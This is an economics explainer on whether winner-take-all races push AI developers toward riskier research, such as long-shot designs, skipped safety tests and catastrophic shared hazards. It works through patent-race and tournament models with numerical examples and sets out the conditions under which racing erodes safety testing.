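# Do Winner-Take-All Incentives Push AI Developers Toward Riskier Research?

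## What is a winner-take-all race, and what is a riskier research strategy?

A winner-take-all race is a contest in which the first or best competitor gets all or nearly all of the reward. Patent races are the standard example, because two firms can spend years on the same invention and the one that finishes second may have nothing to sell. Companies that develop advanced AI also compete to be first, and economists have begun to ask whether such a race pushes them towards riskier research than any of them would choose alone. The idea goes back to two bodies of theory from around 1980. One consists of models of patent races, such as the one in *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979). The other is the theory of tournaments, which *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) developed for pay inside firms. Models of an AI race date from *Racing to the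 Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams gain ground by skimping on safety.

### The race and its prize

A competition turns into a race when a small difference in timing makes a large difference in reward. For example, a firm that makes a patentable discovery a day after its rival can lose the patent. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, describe payoffs that jump at the moment of discovery. They add that a patent does not generally rule out imitation, so the loser may still get some of the reward.

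A tournament is a scheme that pays competitors by rank instead of by how much they produce. Lazear and Rosen give the example of a vice-president whose salary triples on the day of promotion to president, too large a jump to reflect a change in skill. They interpret the president's salary as a prize that makes everyone lower down work harder. A winner-take-all race is the most unequal kind of tournament. In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) describe a contest as a list of prizes, from first place to last, that add up to one. Winner-take-all gives the whole sum to first place, while the most equal list they consider gives the same share to everyone except the last.

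Once a competitor has entered, its behaviour depends on the prize gap, which is the difference between what the winner and the loser receive. Write P for a competitor's chance of winning, W₁ and W₂ for the winner's and loser's prizes, and C for the cost of its work. Its expected payoff is then

P·W₁ + (1 − P)·W₂ − C = W₂ + P·(W₁ − W₂) − C.

The competitor collects at least the loser's prize, W₂, whatever happens, so apart from its costs it can influence only its chance of also collecting the gap between W₂ and the winner's prize. If the gap is $100 million, an extra month of work that raises the chance of winning by two percentage points is worth $2 million, however much the loser receives.

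Economists often assume that the loser of a race gets nothing because it keeps the mathematics simple. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, doubts that this fits real patents, since firms do profit from imitation, and shows that changing the assumption can turn too much research effort into too little. In a numerical example with two identical firms, each chose an effort of 0.167 when the loser got nothing, about twice the 0.085 that would have been best for the pair. When the loser could copy the invention at once and for free, each chose 0.073, below the 0.129 that would have been best for both. Firms do too much when the loser gets nothing because each firm's spending makes its rival more likely to lose. When copying is free, that spending brings both firms closer to having the invention, so each is tempted to let the other pay for the research.

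A race can also fall short of winner-take-all because a lead does not settle who wins. In the model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by a fixed factor. If the factor is one, the winner is random regardless of speed, and as the factor grows, the first lab to arrive becomes almost certain to win. In the baseline, a year's head start multiplies the odds by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of two rivals who are tied wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three were tied. Gan fitted the 2.5 to an assumed speed of research, so it illustrates the model and does not measure the AI market.

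The leader is the competitor currently ahead, and the laggard is the one behind. A large prize does not guarantee that both will keep competing. Fudenberg and colleagues study a patent that is worth pursuing for one firm but not for two, and find that even a tiny head start can make the laggard give up if it has no way to overtake. If research proceeds in stages, so that a lucky breakthrough can put the laggard ahead, the laggard may keep competing.

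### What a developer chooses

Most of the models give a developer some combination of three choices. Effort is the work or resources it puts in to raise its expected result. Spread, which statisticians measure as variance, is how widely its possible results vary around their average. The safety level is the chance that the winning project does not cause a catastrophe, so a safety level of 0.9 means a 0.1 chance of catastrophe.

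In Lazear and Rosen's model, workers choose only their effort. A worker's output is effort plus luck, and they note in a footnote that the worker can't control how widely the luck varies. In Kim and colleagues' model, contestants choose an effort and then add any gamble that leaves the average result unchanged and never takes output below zero. Neither model includes harm to anyone outside the contest, whereas the AI race models add a safety level.

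A payoff is convex when the reward rises faster as the result improves. A gamble then earns more on average than a certain outcome with the same average result. Suppose results of 1, 2 and 3 earn rewards of 1, 4 and 9. A project that reliably delivers 2 earns 4, while a coin flip between 1 and 3 earns 5 on average. A winner-take-all prize is convex in this way for a competitor that expects to fall short, because a bad result leaves it no worse off than the result it expects, while a very good one wins the whole prize.

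Each developer's best choice also depends on what its rivals do, so modelers look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no competitor gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. For example, two shops may both open on Sundays because either would lose customers by closing alone, even though both owners would rather have the day off.

### Three meanings of "risky research"

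The most familiar kind of risky research is a project that may simply fail. Kim and colleagues cite the Rainhill Trials of 1829, a contest that the Liverpool and Manchester railway held to find the best locomotive design. *Cycloped*, which was powered by a horse, was fairly predictable. *Novelty*, the first tank locomotive, could have reached unprecedented power or failed spectacularly. *Rocket*, which combined several of the newest ideas in steam, won. A builder whose engine broke down lost its own time and money, and the railway bought a different engine. An AI company that stakes a year of computing power on an untried design takes the same kind of risk, and if the design disappoints, the company and its investors bear the loss.

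Cutting tests to save time is a different decision, because the project doesn't have to be novel. The developer releases it sooner but knows less about it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses the term "alignment tax" for the progress a developer gives up when it tests whether an AI system behaves as people intend. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this trade-off into a game for pairs of volunteers. A safe move advances a player one step. An unsafe move advances the player one and a half steps and has a higher immediate payoff, but each one adds to the player's chance of a setback, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The setback affects only the player who took the risk, and only if that player wins or ties.

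Research can also be risky because it may cause a catastrophe for everyone, including rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms face a common danger whenever the leader's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh say this common danger distinguishes their model from older models of patent races, including Loury's. Their alternative to racing is pacing, or deliberately advancing AI capabilities more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up.

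Models of a race over time represent the danger as a hazard, which is the rate at which a catastrophe may occur per unit of time, given that it hasn't occurred yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe over a year. Gan also separates the danger of using a capable model, which accumulates each month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which comes with each gain in capability. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, but it also means more months of exposure to existing models. Delay reduces the total danger only if the extra safety knowledge lowers it by more than the extra exposure raises it.

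The three meanings overlap in practice. Skipped tests may lead to nothing worse than an embarrassing recall, as in the volunteers' game, or may cause a catastrophe. But a strategy can also be risky in one sense and not in another. A developer with a dependable recipe for building a dangerous system has a narrow spread and a high catastrophe probability, while one with a wild idea for a harmless system has a wide spread and a low catastrophe probability.

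When classic tournament theory lets competitors choose their risks, it deals with long shots, while the worry about AI is skipped tests and catastrophes. Kim and colleagues find that winner-take-all prizes draw the most effort from contestants under a wide range of cost assumptions, even when contestants can gamble. That result is useful to an organiser who wants good locomotives, but it doesn't support a winner-take-all race in AI, because the worst outcome in the model is an output of zero, while the worst outcome in AI is a large loss for people who never entered. Tan similarly criticises the theory of investment under uncertainty for capping a failed developer's loss at its sunk cost, the money it has spent and cannot recover.

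The two kinds of risk also help competitors in different ways. A long shot of the kind Kim and colleagues study makes results more variable without changing the average, so it appeals mainly to someone who would otherwise lose. Cutting tests brings the whole schedule forward, which can help a leader protecting a small lead as well as a laggard. Evidence that leaders avoid long shots, in sport for example, would therefore not show that leading AI developers test carefully.

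Whether society benefits from many teams taking risks can depend on the kind of risk. Suppose ten teams each pursue an independent long shot with a 10 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent, and one success may be all that anyone needs. If the ten teams instead each finish a project with an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is also about 65 percent.

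### What the argument needs

A small example shows how a race can change a developer's decision about safety testing. Two evenly matched developers compete for a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. Testing makes a project completely safe. A developer that skips testing has an 80 percent chance of beating a rival that tests. But if an untested project wins, there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both developers with nothing. The table gives one developer's expected payoff.

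| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | 50 | 20 |
| **Developer skips tests** | 72 | 45 |

A developer working alone would run the tests, because it would be sure of the prize and skipping them would turn a certain 100 into an average of 90. In the race, skipping yields more on average whatever the rival does: 72 instead of 50 if the rival tests, and 45 instead of 20 if the rival skips. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to skip. Both developers would prefer that both test, since each would then expect 50 instead of 45, and the world would avoid the 10 percent probability of catastrophe it faces when both skip.

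The result depends on three conditions, and in this example removing any one of them is enough to reverse it.

For the race to reward skipping tests, the prize has to go mainly to the winner. If the two developers split the 100 evenly whoever finishes first, skipping the tests against a careful rival yields 46, less than the 50 from testing. Testing is also the better response to a rival that skips. Prize sharing, meaning any arrangement that gives the losers part of what the winner gains, weakens the incentive to skip tests by narrowing the gap between winning and losing. Models of AI races differ in how wide they assume that gap is. Tan assumes that whoever comes second to human-level AI gets approximately nothing. In Gan's baseline, the labs compete for half of the industry's value and hold equal stakes in the other half. How closely the real industry matches either assumption is an empirical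 question.

Taking more risk must also improve the developer's chance of winning, for example by speeding up its work. If skipping the tests left the odds at fifty-fifty, the developer would have no reason to skip them, because it would earn 45 instead of 50. There is reason to expect a trade-off between safety and speed in AI because, as Gan points out, safety research and capability research use the same chips, so computing power used for one is unavailable for the other. But the trade-off may not hold for every kind of safety work. Tests that catch faults early could save a developer time, and customers may avoid a product they do not trust.

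The last condition is that the developer does not bear the full loss. Suppose the catastrophe would also cause losses of 1,000 to the rest of the world, and a rule made the responsible developer pay for them. A developer that skipped the tests against a careful rival would then expect to pay 80, turning its payoff of 72 into a loss of 8. Without such a rule, the developer counts only its own potential losses. The danger it creates for others, and so does not count, is the hazard externality. In Gan's model of three equal labs, a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the stakes of all three, so each lab weighs only a third of the industry's loss when it decides how fast to go. Gan's calculation understates the externality because it leaves out losses to people outside the labs.

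## Why does paying only the winner reward a wide spread of outcomes?

A gamble can raise a competitor's chance of finishing first even if it doesn't improve the average result. To separate this from the effect of hard work, suppose that effort is fixed and each competitor can change only how widely its results vary. Suppose also that a failed gamble harms nobody outside the contest.

### Convex payoffs and limited liability

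The mathematics behind the attraction of gambling is Jensen's inequality, named after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen. If X is an uncertain result, E stands for the average and f is a convex payoff, then

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]).

The left side is the average reward from the gamble, and the right side is the reward from getting the average result for certain. The earlier coin flip between results of 1 and 3 is one example. The inequality holds because a convex payoff curve never dips below a straight line laid against it at the average result. If rewards followed that line, good and bad luck would cancel out, and the gamble would earn on average exactly what the average result earns. Because rewards follow the curve instead, the gamble earns at least that much. With a concave payoff, which rises more slowly as the result improves, the inequality reverses and gambling lowers the average reward.

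Limited liability, the rule that a firm's owners can't lose more than they put into it, creates a convex payoff. Suppose a firm owes its lenders $100 million. A cautious project will bring in $110 million, which leaves the owners $10 million. A risky project is equally likely to bring in $180 million or $20 million, so it averages only $100 million. The owners would keep either $80 million or nothing, an average of $40 million, so they prefer the risky project even though it brings in less on average. The lenders' expected repayment falls from $100 million to $60 million. If the owners had to cover any shortfall, the risky project would earn them nothing on average and they would choose the cautious one.

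A winner-take-all prize similarly protects a competitor who is behind, but it acts as a concave payoff for the leader. If a rival has already finished with a result of 10, a competitor heading for 8 has nothing to lose by gambling, while one heading for 12 gains nothing by reaching 20 and loses the prize if it falls below 10.

### How position and the number of rivals change the odds

Rivals do not usually know each other's results in advance. Suppose instead that each competitor's result follows a bell curve, and measure spread by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. If one competitor has average a and spread s, and its only rival has average b and spread t, the first wins with probability

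P = Φ((a − b) / √(s² + t²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If two rivals have the same average, the fraction is zero and each wins half the time whatever their spreads, so neither has a reason to widen its spread. A laggard has a reason to, because a larger spread shrinks the fraction and raises its chance of winning towards one half. The table gives that chance when the laggard's average is one unit below the leader's.

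| | Leader's spread is 1 | Leader's spread is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Laggard's spread is 1** | 24% | 38% |
| **Laggard's spread is 3** | 38% | 41% |

The laggard has a better chance of winning with the wide spread, whatever the leader does. The leader wins whenever the laggard doesn't, so the leader does better with the narrow spread. If these are the only options, in equilibrium the laggard gambles and the leader plays safe, and the leader's chance of winning drops from 76 to 62 percent.

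The laggard would even accept a lower average result in exchange for a wider spread. With a spread of 3, its average could fall by another 1.2 units, more than doubling its deficit, before its chance of winning fell back to 24 percent. A developer that earned money in proportion to its average result would turn down a project that lowered that average.

The better competitor also wins less often when its rival gambles, so the contest becomes a less reliable way to find out who is best. *Less competition, more meritocracy?* (Fang and Noe, 2018) makes this argument about grades and promotions. In the paper's model, stiffer competition leads contestants to take more risk, and the added luck weakens the link between ability and selection.

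With three competitors, even equals want to gamble. Let two of them have a spread of 1 and the third a spread of s. The third one's chance of finishing first is

P = 1/4 + arcsin(s² / (s² + 1)) / 2π,

with the angle in radians. This gives one third when s is 1, 43 percent when s is 3 and 48 percent when s is 10. A competitor with a very wide spread finishes far above or far below the other two, and about half the time it is far above. Its rivals, who stay close to the average, share the remaining wins between them.

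The advantage disappears once everyone copies it. If all three choose a spread of 3, each wins a third of the time, but a competitor that went back to 1 on its own would win only 27 percent of the time. So each keeps the wider spread, even though none of them benefits from it. The incentive to widen the spread grows with more competitors, because an equal share of the wins shrinks towards zero, while a competitor that alone chooses a wide enough spread still wins almost half the time.

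The number of winners also matters. If the top two of three competitors received equal prizes, the one with a spread of 10 would win a prize 52 percent of the time, less than the 67 percent it could expect if it behaved like the others. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) describes a general rule that Gaba and colleagues published in 2004 for equal competitors and symmetric gambles. When fewer than half of the competitors win, they all take as much risk as they can, and when more than half win, they take none.

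This arithmetic suggests that an AI company well behind the leader has the most to gain from an untried design. It also suggests that two companies in a close race have less reason to gamble on such a design than five companies in a close race. Researchers have looked for similar behaviour among athletes and fund managers.

### Why a convex pay scheme may not make a manager bolder

Jensen's inequality concerns average pay, but a person who dislikes risk does not choose by average pay. Suppose a manager's satisfaction grows with the square root of income. In the example where results of 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 4 and 9, those rewards are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the manager, who is indifferent between a coin flip between results of 1 and 3 and a certain result of 2. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of income, the manager refuses the coin flip, even though it pays 5 on average instead of 4. The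 pay scheme is convex in both cases, but the manager's dislike of risk cancels that effect in the first case and outweighs it in the second.

Economists have studied this problem mainly through stock options, which pay a manager the amount by which the share price exceeds a set level, and nothing if it falls short. Stephen Ross (2004), in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness*, separated the effect of this convex payoff from two others. Options magnify the effect of share price changes on the manager's wealth, which makes a cautious manager want a steadier price. They also make the manager richer, and people's tolerance for risk can change with their wealth.

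The magnifying effect can be strong enough to reverse the usual prediction. In *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, Carpenter (2000) derived the best investment policy for a risk-averse manager who holds an option on the assets under management. In some situations the manager takes less risk than when investing personal money, and giving the manager more options reduces the risk further. But when the assets are close to worthless, the manager takes enormous risks because, like the laggard in a race, the manager has almost nothing left to lose.

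Aversion to risk matters less when the reward is a single prize. Seel and Strack (2012), in *Gambling in Contests*, point out that a contestant who can only win or lose wants the highest chance of winning, whatever its attitude to risk. There is no middling outcome for a cautious contestant to prefer. Real companies have other things to protect, such as revenue from existing products and their executives' jobs, so caution may still restrain them. How much depends on the size of those stakes compared with the prize.

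### When contestants can design any gamble

Bell curves are symmetric, so they can't describe gambles that usually bring a small gain and occasionally ruin. Seel and Strack's model allows such gambles. Their example is a casino tournament in which every player starts with the same number of chips, gambles in private and may stop at any time. A player who runs out of chips must stop, and whoever finishes with the most chips wins the pot.

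Suppose the casino's odds are fair and everyone starts with 100 chips. If all the others kept their chips, one player could gamble until reaching 101 chips or losing everything, and would reach 101 and win the pot about 99 percent of the time. So even two equal rivals have a reason to gamble, unlike in the bell-curve case, because accepting a small chance of losing everything can make a narrow win nearly certain. Skipping a safety test may be a similar gamble that saves a little time in most cases and causes a disaster in a few.

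In equilibrium the rivals also gamble, and nobody can know how many chips will be enough. Each player must be indifferent between stopping and carrying on, since otherwise it would change its plan. With fair odds, this requires the chance of winning to rise in a straight line with the number of chips. If it curved upwards anywhere, Jensen's inequality would make further gambling worthwhile there. For n players who start with 100 chips each, the line runs from zero at no chips to certainty at 100n. A player with x chips wins only if all n − 1 rivals have fewer, so the probability that any one player finishes with at most x chips is

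F(x) = (x / 100n)^(1/(n−1)).

The table shows what this formula implies. The average is 100 chips in every row.

| Players | Most chips a player may finish with | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 58 |
| 3 | 300 | 75 | 89 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 206 |

With ten players, at least half can expect to finish with almost nothing, while a few finish with several times their starting stake. Each player's average result is still the same as before.

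A player who starts behind gambles more. Suppose one player has 100 chips and the other has 50. The player with 50 starts by gambling until it has either 100 chips or none, and with fair odds each happens half the time. If it catches up, it then plays exactly as its rival does and has an even chance of winning, so it wins a quarter of the time overall.

However, laggards do not gamble in every model. Noe and Fang (2015), in *Skewing the odds*, study contests for several identical prizes in which contestants know their own ability but not their rivals'. When the gap between strong and weak contestants is large enough, the weak ones choose results with little variation and never beat a strong one. They compete with each other instead, for the prizes left over when there are too few strong contestants to take them all. A distant laggard in a winner-take-all race has no such alternative, because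 there is only one prize.

Seel and Strack show that players will gamble even when the casino's odds lose them chips on average, because only their rank matters. Losses are largest when the odds are moderately unfavourable, since players stop quickly when the odds are worse. By their formula, two players lose at most about 9 percent of their chips on average. At the odds that produce this loss, a player who tried to double their chips before going broke would succeed about 14 percent of the time. With ten players at the same odds, the average loss rises to about 52 percent.

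### More unequal prizes

Fang and colleagues extend this kind of contest to any list of prizes. Their contestants can choose any distribution of results with a fixed average and no values below zero. Without that floor, a contestant could keep improving its odds by risking ever larger losses with ever smaller probability. In fund management, limited liability provides the floor, since investors can't lose more than they put in.

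For a given number of contestants, paying only the winner produces the widest spread of results of any prize list. Giving everyone except the last contestant the same prize produces the narrowest. With ten contestants and an average result of 100, the standard deviation is 206 when only the winner is paid and 23 when everyone but the last is. The highest possible result is 1,000 under winner-take-all, compared with 111 in the other contest. Adding contestants without adding prizes always widens the spread.

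The size of the prize doesn't affect which gambles contestants choose in this model. Ten contestants choose the same gambles whether the prize is $1 million or $1 billion, and whether or not all nine losers receive the same consolation payment. They give up nothing by gambling, so even a small prize gap makes it worthwhile. The earlier example of two AI developers was different because an untested project could destroy the prize, which gave each developer something to weigh against the chance of winning. A smaller prize gap can reduce risk-taking only if the gamble endangers something the competitor values.

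The way prizes are spread across the ranks affects how much risk contestants take, but making the prizes more equal can increase that risk. Fang and colleagues consider four contestants who compete for prizes of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Moving 0.75 from the top prize to the bottom one leaves prizes of 3.25, 3, 2 and 1.75, and contestants take more risk. Their choices depend on how much each prize exceeds the lowest one, and third place is now only slightly better than last. A contestant that would have settled for a safe third place therefore has less to lose by gambling.

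These results all hold average performance fixed. Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, instead study contestants who can choose how hard to work but not how much risk to take. They find that more unequal prizes or additional rivals always reduce effort when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Contestants vary their effort so that rivals cannot predict it, and stronger competition makes them vary it more. By Jensen's inequality, a mixture of high and low effort costs more than steady effort with the same average, because very high effort is so expensive.

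Kim and colleagues show that contestants who can gamble on a risky design can be unpredictable without varying how hard they work. This is why winner-take-all prizes can draw out the most effort in their model. In Hvide's 2002 model, by contrast, competitors who can widen their spread of outcomes without giving anything up take as much risk as possible and work less.

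## What happens when competitors choose both effort and risk?

A competitor that can gamble may also decide to work less. Hvide's model and Kim and colleagues' model have opposite results on how far effort falls. The models differ in when competitors choose their gambles and which gambles they can choose. In both models, as before, a failed gamble harms nobody outside the contest.

### Effort when luck is fixed

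Output in Lazear and Rosen's tournament is effort, e, plus luck that averages zero. With two workers, a little extra effort matters only if it turns a narrow loss into a win, so its value depends on how likely a near-tie is. When both work equally hard, this likelihood is g(0), the height at zero of the probability curve for the difference between the two workers' luck. Each worker adds effort until the cost of a little more, C′(e), equals what it is expected to bring in:

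C′(e) = (W₁ − W₂) · g(0).

Suppose the prize gap is 100, the loser gets nothing and effort costs e²/2, so that C′(e) is simply e. If each worker's luck follows a bell curve with spread s, then g(0) is about 0.282/s and

e = 28.2 / s.

| Spread of each worker | Effort of each | Cost of effort | Average prize | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 6 | 50 | 44 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2 | 50 | 48 |

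The two workers put in the same effort, so each wins half the time whatever the spread. Their effort increases the employer's output but doesn't improve either worker's chances. An employer who wanted 7.1 units of effort at a spread of 8 would have to double the prize gap to 200. Lazear and Rosen show that, with the right prize gap, a tournament can produce the same efficient level of effort as paying workers for each unit they produce.

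The formula fails when luck plays too small a part. At a spread of 2, it gives an effort of 14.1. That effort would cost a worker about 99 for an average prize of 50, so the worker would do better not to try. Lazear and Rosen note that an equilibrium of this kind exists only when chance plays a significant part.

### Why both rivals may want more luck

Lazear and Rosen thought that letting workers choose how much their output varies would make no difference if the workers were indifferent to risk. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, found instead that when workers have this choice, the only equilibrium is high risk with low effort.

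In the example, suppose the workers first choose a spread of 4 or 8, then see each other's choice and decide how hard to work. If both choose 4, each nets 25. If one chooses 4 and the other 8, each puts in 4.5 units of effort and nets 40. If both choose 8, each nets 44. Each worker therefore does better by choosing the wider spread, whatever the rival does. If there were no upper limit on the spread, effort would shrink towards zero and each worker's payoff would approach 50.

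Both workers would like to agree to work less, but neither could trust the other to keep the agreement. When both take large risks, luck has so much influence on who wins that working harder than the rival is hardly worth the effort, so both can work less without relying on trust. Kräkel (2007), in *Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players*, compares this to "implicit collusion". The organiser pays the same prizes for less output, although Hvide shows that giving the top prize to the most moderate result can restore effort.

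This equilibrium depends on the rival seeing the worker's choice of spread before deciding how hard to work. Suppose the rival has already chosen a spread of 8 and an effort of 3.5. A worker who secretly chose a spread of 4 and an effort of 4.4 would win 54 percent of the time and net 44.2 instead of 43.8. Even that small gain gives the worker a reason to deviate, so the original choices would no longer be an equilibrium.

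In Kim and colleagues' model, contestants choose their effort and their gamble at the same time, so they can't use a gamble to persuade a rival to ease off. With the same prize and the same cost of effort, two contestants would each put in 7.1 units and net 25. In equilibrium, each contestant's output is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and 14.1, so one more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by about 7 percentage points, which is worth about 7. Output also can't fall below zero, which limits how much a contestant who puts in little effort can gamble, because someone with a low average output has little to lose. Kim and colleagues add that earlier models, including Hvide's, restrict the kinds of gamble that competitors may choose.

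Improving the chance of an exceptional result may also be costly. In *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026), each contestant can choose any distribution of possible results, at a cost that depends on the whole distribution. More unequal prizes then make output both higher on average and riskier. This result depends on each further step up in performance adding no more to a contestant's costs than the step before. That assumption may not hold for AI research if the last improvements to a system are the most expensive.

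Hvide's result is therefore strongest where gambles are free and visible. Testing a new AI design is rarely free, since a developer may have to train a large model to find out whether it works.

### When one competitor is ahead

When effort is fixed, the competitor who is behind gambles and the leader plays safe. Kräkel and Sliwka (2004) found in *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments* that when competitors also choose how hard to work, both may gamble or both may play safe.

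Their model gives one competitor a head start of d units of output. Both competitors still put in equal effort, but extra effort now matters when luck almost exactly cancels the head start. With the same cost of effort as before,

e = (W₁ − W₂) · g(d),

where g(d) is the height of the same probability curve at d instead of at zero. A wider spread flattens this curve in the middle and raises it at the edges. If the lead is small, more luck therefore makes both competitors work less. If the lead is large, more luck gives the laggard a real chance, so the laggard works harder and the leader has to respond. Kräkel and Sliwka call this the effort effect. They call the change in each side's odds the likelihood effect, which always favours a wide spread for the laggard and a narrow one for the leader.

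The table applies their model to the earlier example, with a prize gap of 100 and spreads of 4 or 8.

| Lead | Who chooses the wide spread | Effort of each | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Neither | 6.6 | 64% | 42 | 14 |
| 2 | Laggard only | 4.4 | 59% | 49 | 32 |
| 2 | Both | 3.5 | 57% | 51 | 37 |
| 12 | Neither | 0.7 | 98% | 98 | 1 |
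| 12 | Laggard only | 1.8 | 91% | 89 | 7 |
| 12 | Both | 2.0 | 86% | 84 | 12 |

A leader who is 2 units ahead chooses the wide spread even though it makes winning less likely, because the effort saved is worth more than the lost chance of the prize. If the prize gap were below about 53, there would be less effort to save, and the usual pattern would hold: the leader would play safe while the laggard gambled. That pattern also holds with a lead of 12, where the laggard's gamble makes both sides work harder.

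The opposite exception, a laggard who plays safe, looks less secure. It requires a large lead and a large prize gap, so that the laggard prefers to avoid risk and keep both sides' effort low. In this example, the prize gap would have to exceed about 530. But with a gap that large, a laggard facing a narrow spread of outcomes could quadruple its effort, catch up with the leader and do far better, so the equilibrium assumed in the calculation no longer holds.

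Competitors can also differ in how much they want the prize. In Kräkel's 2007 model, the keener competitor works harder. If the available spreads are limited, the less keen one may prefer the narrow spread, because extra luck can provoke its rival into working so much harder that its own chances fall. If spreads are unlimited, it does best to choose the widest possible and turn the contest into a lottery. In one version of the model, the less keen competitor also dislikes risk more. It still takes the bigger gamble, because winning is worth less to it and it wants to avoid the effort of a hard contest.

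A stronger competitor may also gamble to make its rival give up. Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck (2008), in *Risk Taking in Winner-Take-All Competition*, study a challenger who chooses the spread before both sides decide whether to work hard. Suppose hard work costs the stronger side 10 and the weaker side 30. A side that works hard against one that doesn't wins 90 percent of the time with a narrow spread and 70 percent with a wide one. If the stronger side is the challenger, its choice depends on the prize:

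- If the prize is 60, the weaker side never finds hard work worthwhile. The stronger side chooses the narrow spread, which gives it 44 instead of 32.
- If the prize is 100, the weaker side works hard when the spread is narrow and gives up when it is wide. The stronger side gambles and gets 60 instead of 40.
- If the prize is 200, both sides work hard whatever the spread. Each wins half the time, and the stronger side gets 90 either way.

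A bigger prize can first lead a favourite to take more risk, and then, as it grows further, make the favourite's choice of risk irrelevant. Taking more risk in the middle case requires a favourite who thinks quite far ahead, and volunteers in Kräkel and colleagues' own laboratory test did not reliably behave that way.

### Competitors who overrate themselves

These competitors all judge their own chances correctly. Jacober and Santos-Pinto, in *Less Risk, More Effort*, instead consider two equally able players who each overestimate their own output. Each knows the other is overconfident but trusts its own estimate, so both believe they are ahead. Taking more risk would still save them effort, but each now thinks it would also endanger its lead.

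In their numerical example, players choose between spreads of 2 and 4. If each overestimates its output by less than about 0.93 units, both choose the wide spread, as players with accurate estimates would. If each overestimates by more than about 0.96 units, both choose the narrow one. Effort then nearly doubles, from 0.73 to 1.38, because the outcome depends less on luck. Effort falls as the players become more overconfident, since each thinks it can win with less effort. Once they overestimate their output by more than 3.33 units, they work less than accurate players would.

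If only one player is overconfident, that player works less than its accurate rival and is more likely to lose. It may also choose the narrow spread while the rival chooses the wide one, but the reverse never happens.

Jacober and Santos-Pinto write that their results also hold when the players choose spread and effort at the same time, but this appears to be a mistake. The rival can't respond to a spread chosen at the same time, so a wide spread can't reduce the rival's effort, and a player who feels even slightly ahead would want the narrow one. The correction strengthens their main point, because even mild overconfidence would then be enough to make players choose the narrow spread.

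An AI company that wrongly believes it is leading may therefore stick to a proven design. The model leaves out a different error, which is being too confident that a system is safe.

### Are AI developers trying to save effort?

Hvide's argument applies to AI only if developers would welcome a contest in which everyone spends less, and would take risks to bring it about. Their spending shows little sign of this. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. Spending plans for the year rose from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five biggest technology companies can no longer cover their spending from their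 operations alone.

High spending does not by itself refute the model, because effort also rises with the prize gap. If the gap grew tenfold while the spread doubled, effort would still be five times as high. With the old spread it would have been ten times as high, but nobody can observe that case. Capital spending is also an imperfect measure of effort in the race, because much of it pays for data centres that serve customers. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports strong demand for AI alongside the "monstrous" spending. Companies would probably spend some of this money even without a race.

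The model's assumption about timing is a bigger problem. Jacober and Santos-Pinto argue that firms in research races often learn which technology a rival is pursuing, through patents, announcements or rumours, and then set their budgets. In AI the order is often closer to the reverse. The largest companies announce spending plans for the year ahead, while developers keep many details of their designs secret. A rival won't cut its budget in response to a gamble it doesn't know about, and if it has already ordered its chips, it may find out too late to cut.

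Some developers may also be close to the most they can spend. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity. A cut of only 3 percent at one company is thin evidence about the industry, but it shows that physical limits can restrict effort even when the incentive to do more remains.

Suppose that neither competitor in the earlier example could put in more than 3 units of effort. Equal rivals would want to exceed that limit at either spread, so both would stay at it and net 45.5 whether they gambled or not. This removes the effort effect, which was Hvide's reason for equals to gamble, but leaves the likelihood effect. A leader who is 2 units ahead now wins 64 percent of the time if both spreads are narrow and 57 percent if both are wide. Gambling also no longer saves the leader any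 effort, so it goes back to playing safe, while the laggard still gambles.

A bigger prize also can't increase effort at this limit, but a developer that has bought all the chips it can get may still be able to finish sooner by skipping tests.

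## Do rivals choose riskier research projects than society would want?

Risky research can be good for everyone, because people can use the best result and ignore the rest. Suppose ten teams work independently on a better battery, and each team's result follows a bell curve with an average of 100. If the standard deviation is 10, the best of the ten results averages about 115. If it is 30, the best result averages about 146, although the typical team does no better. A race that pushes developers to take more risk may therefore benefit society. Economists test whether rivals take too much risk by comparing the projects rivals choose with those a planner would choose to get the greatest total benefit after costs.

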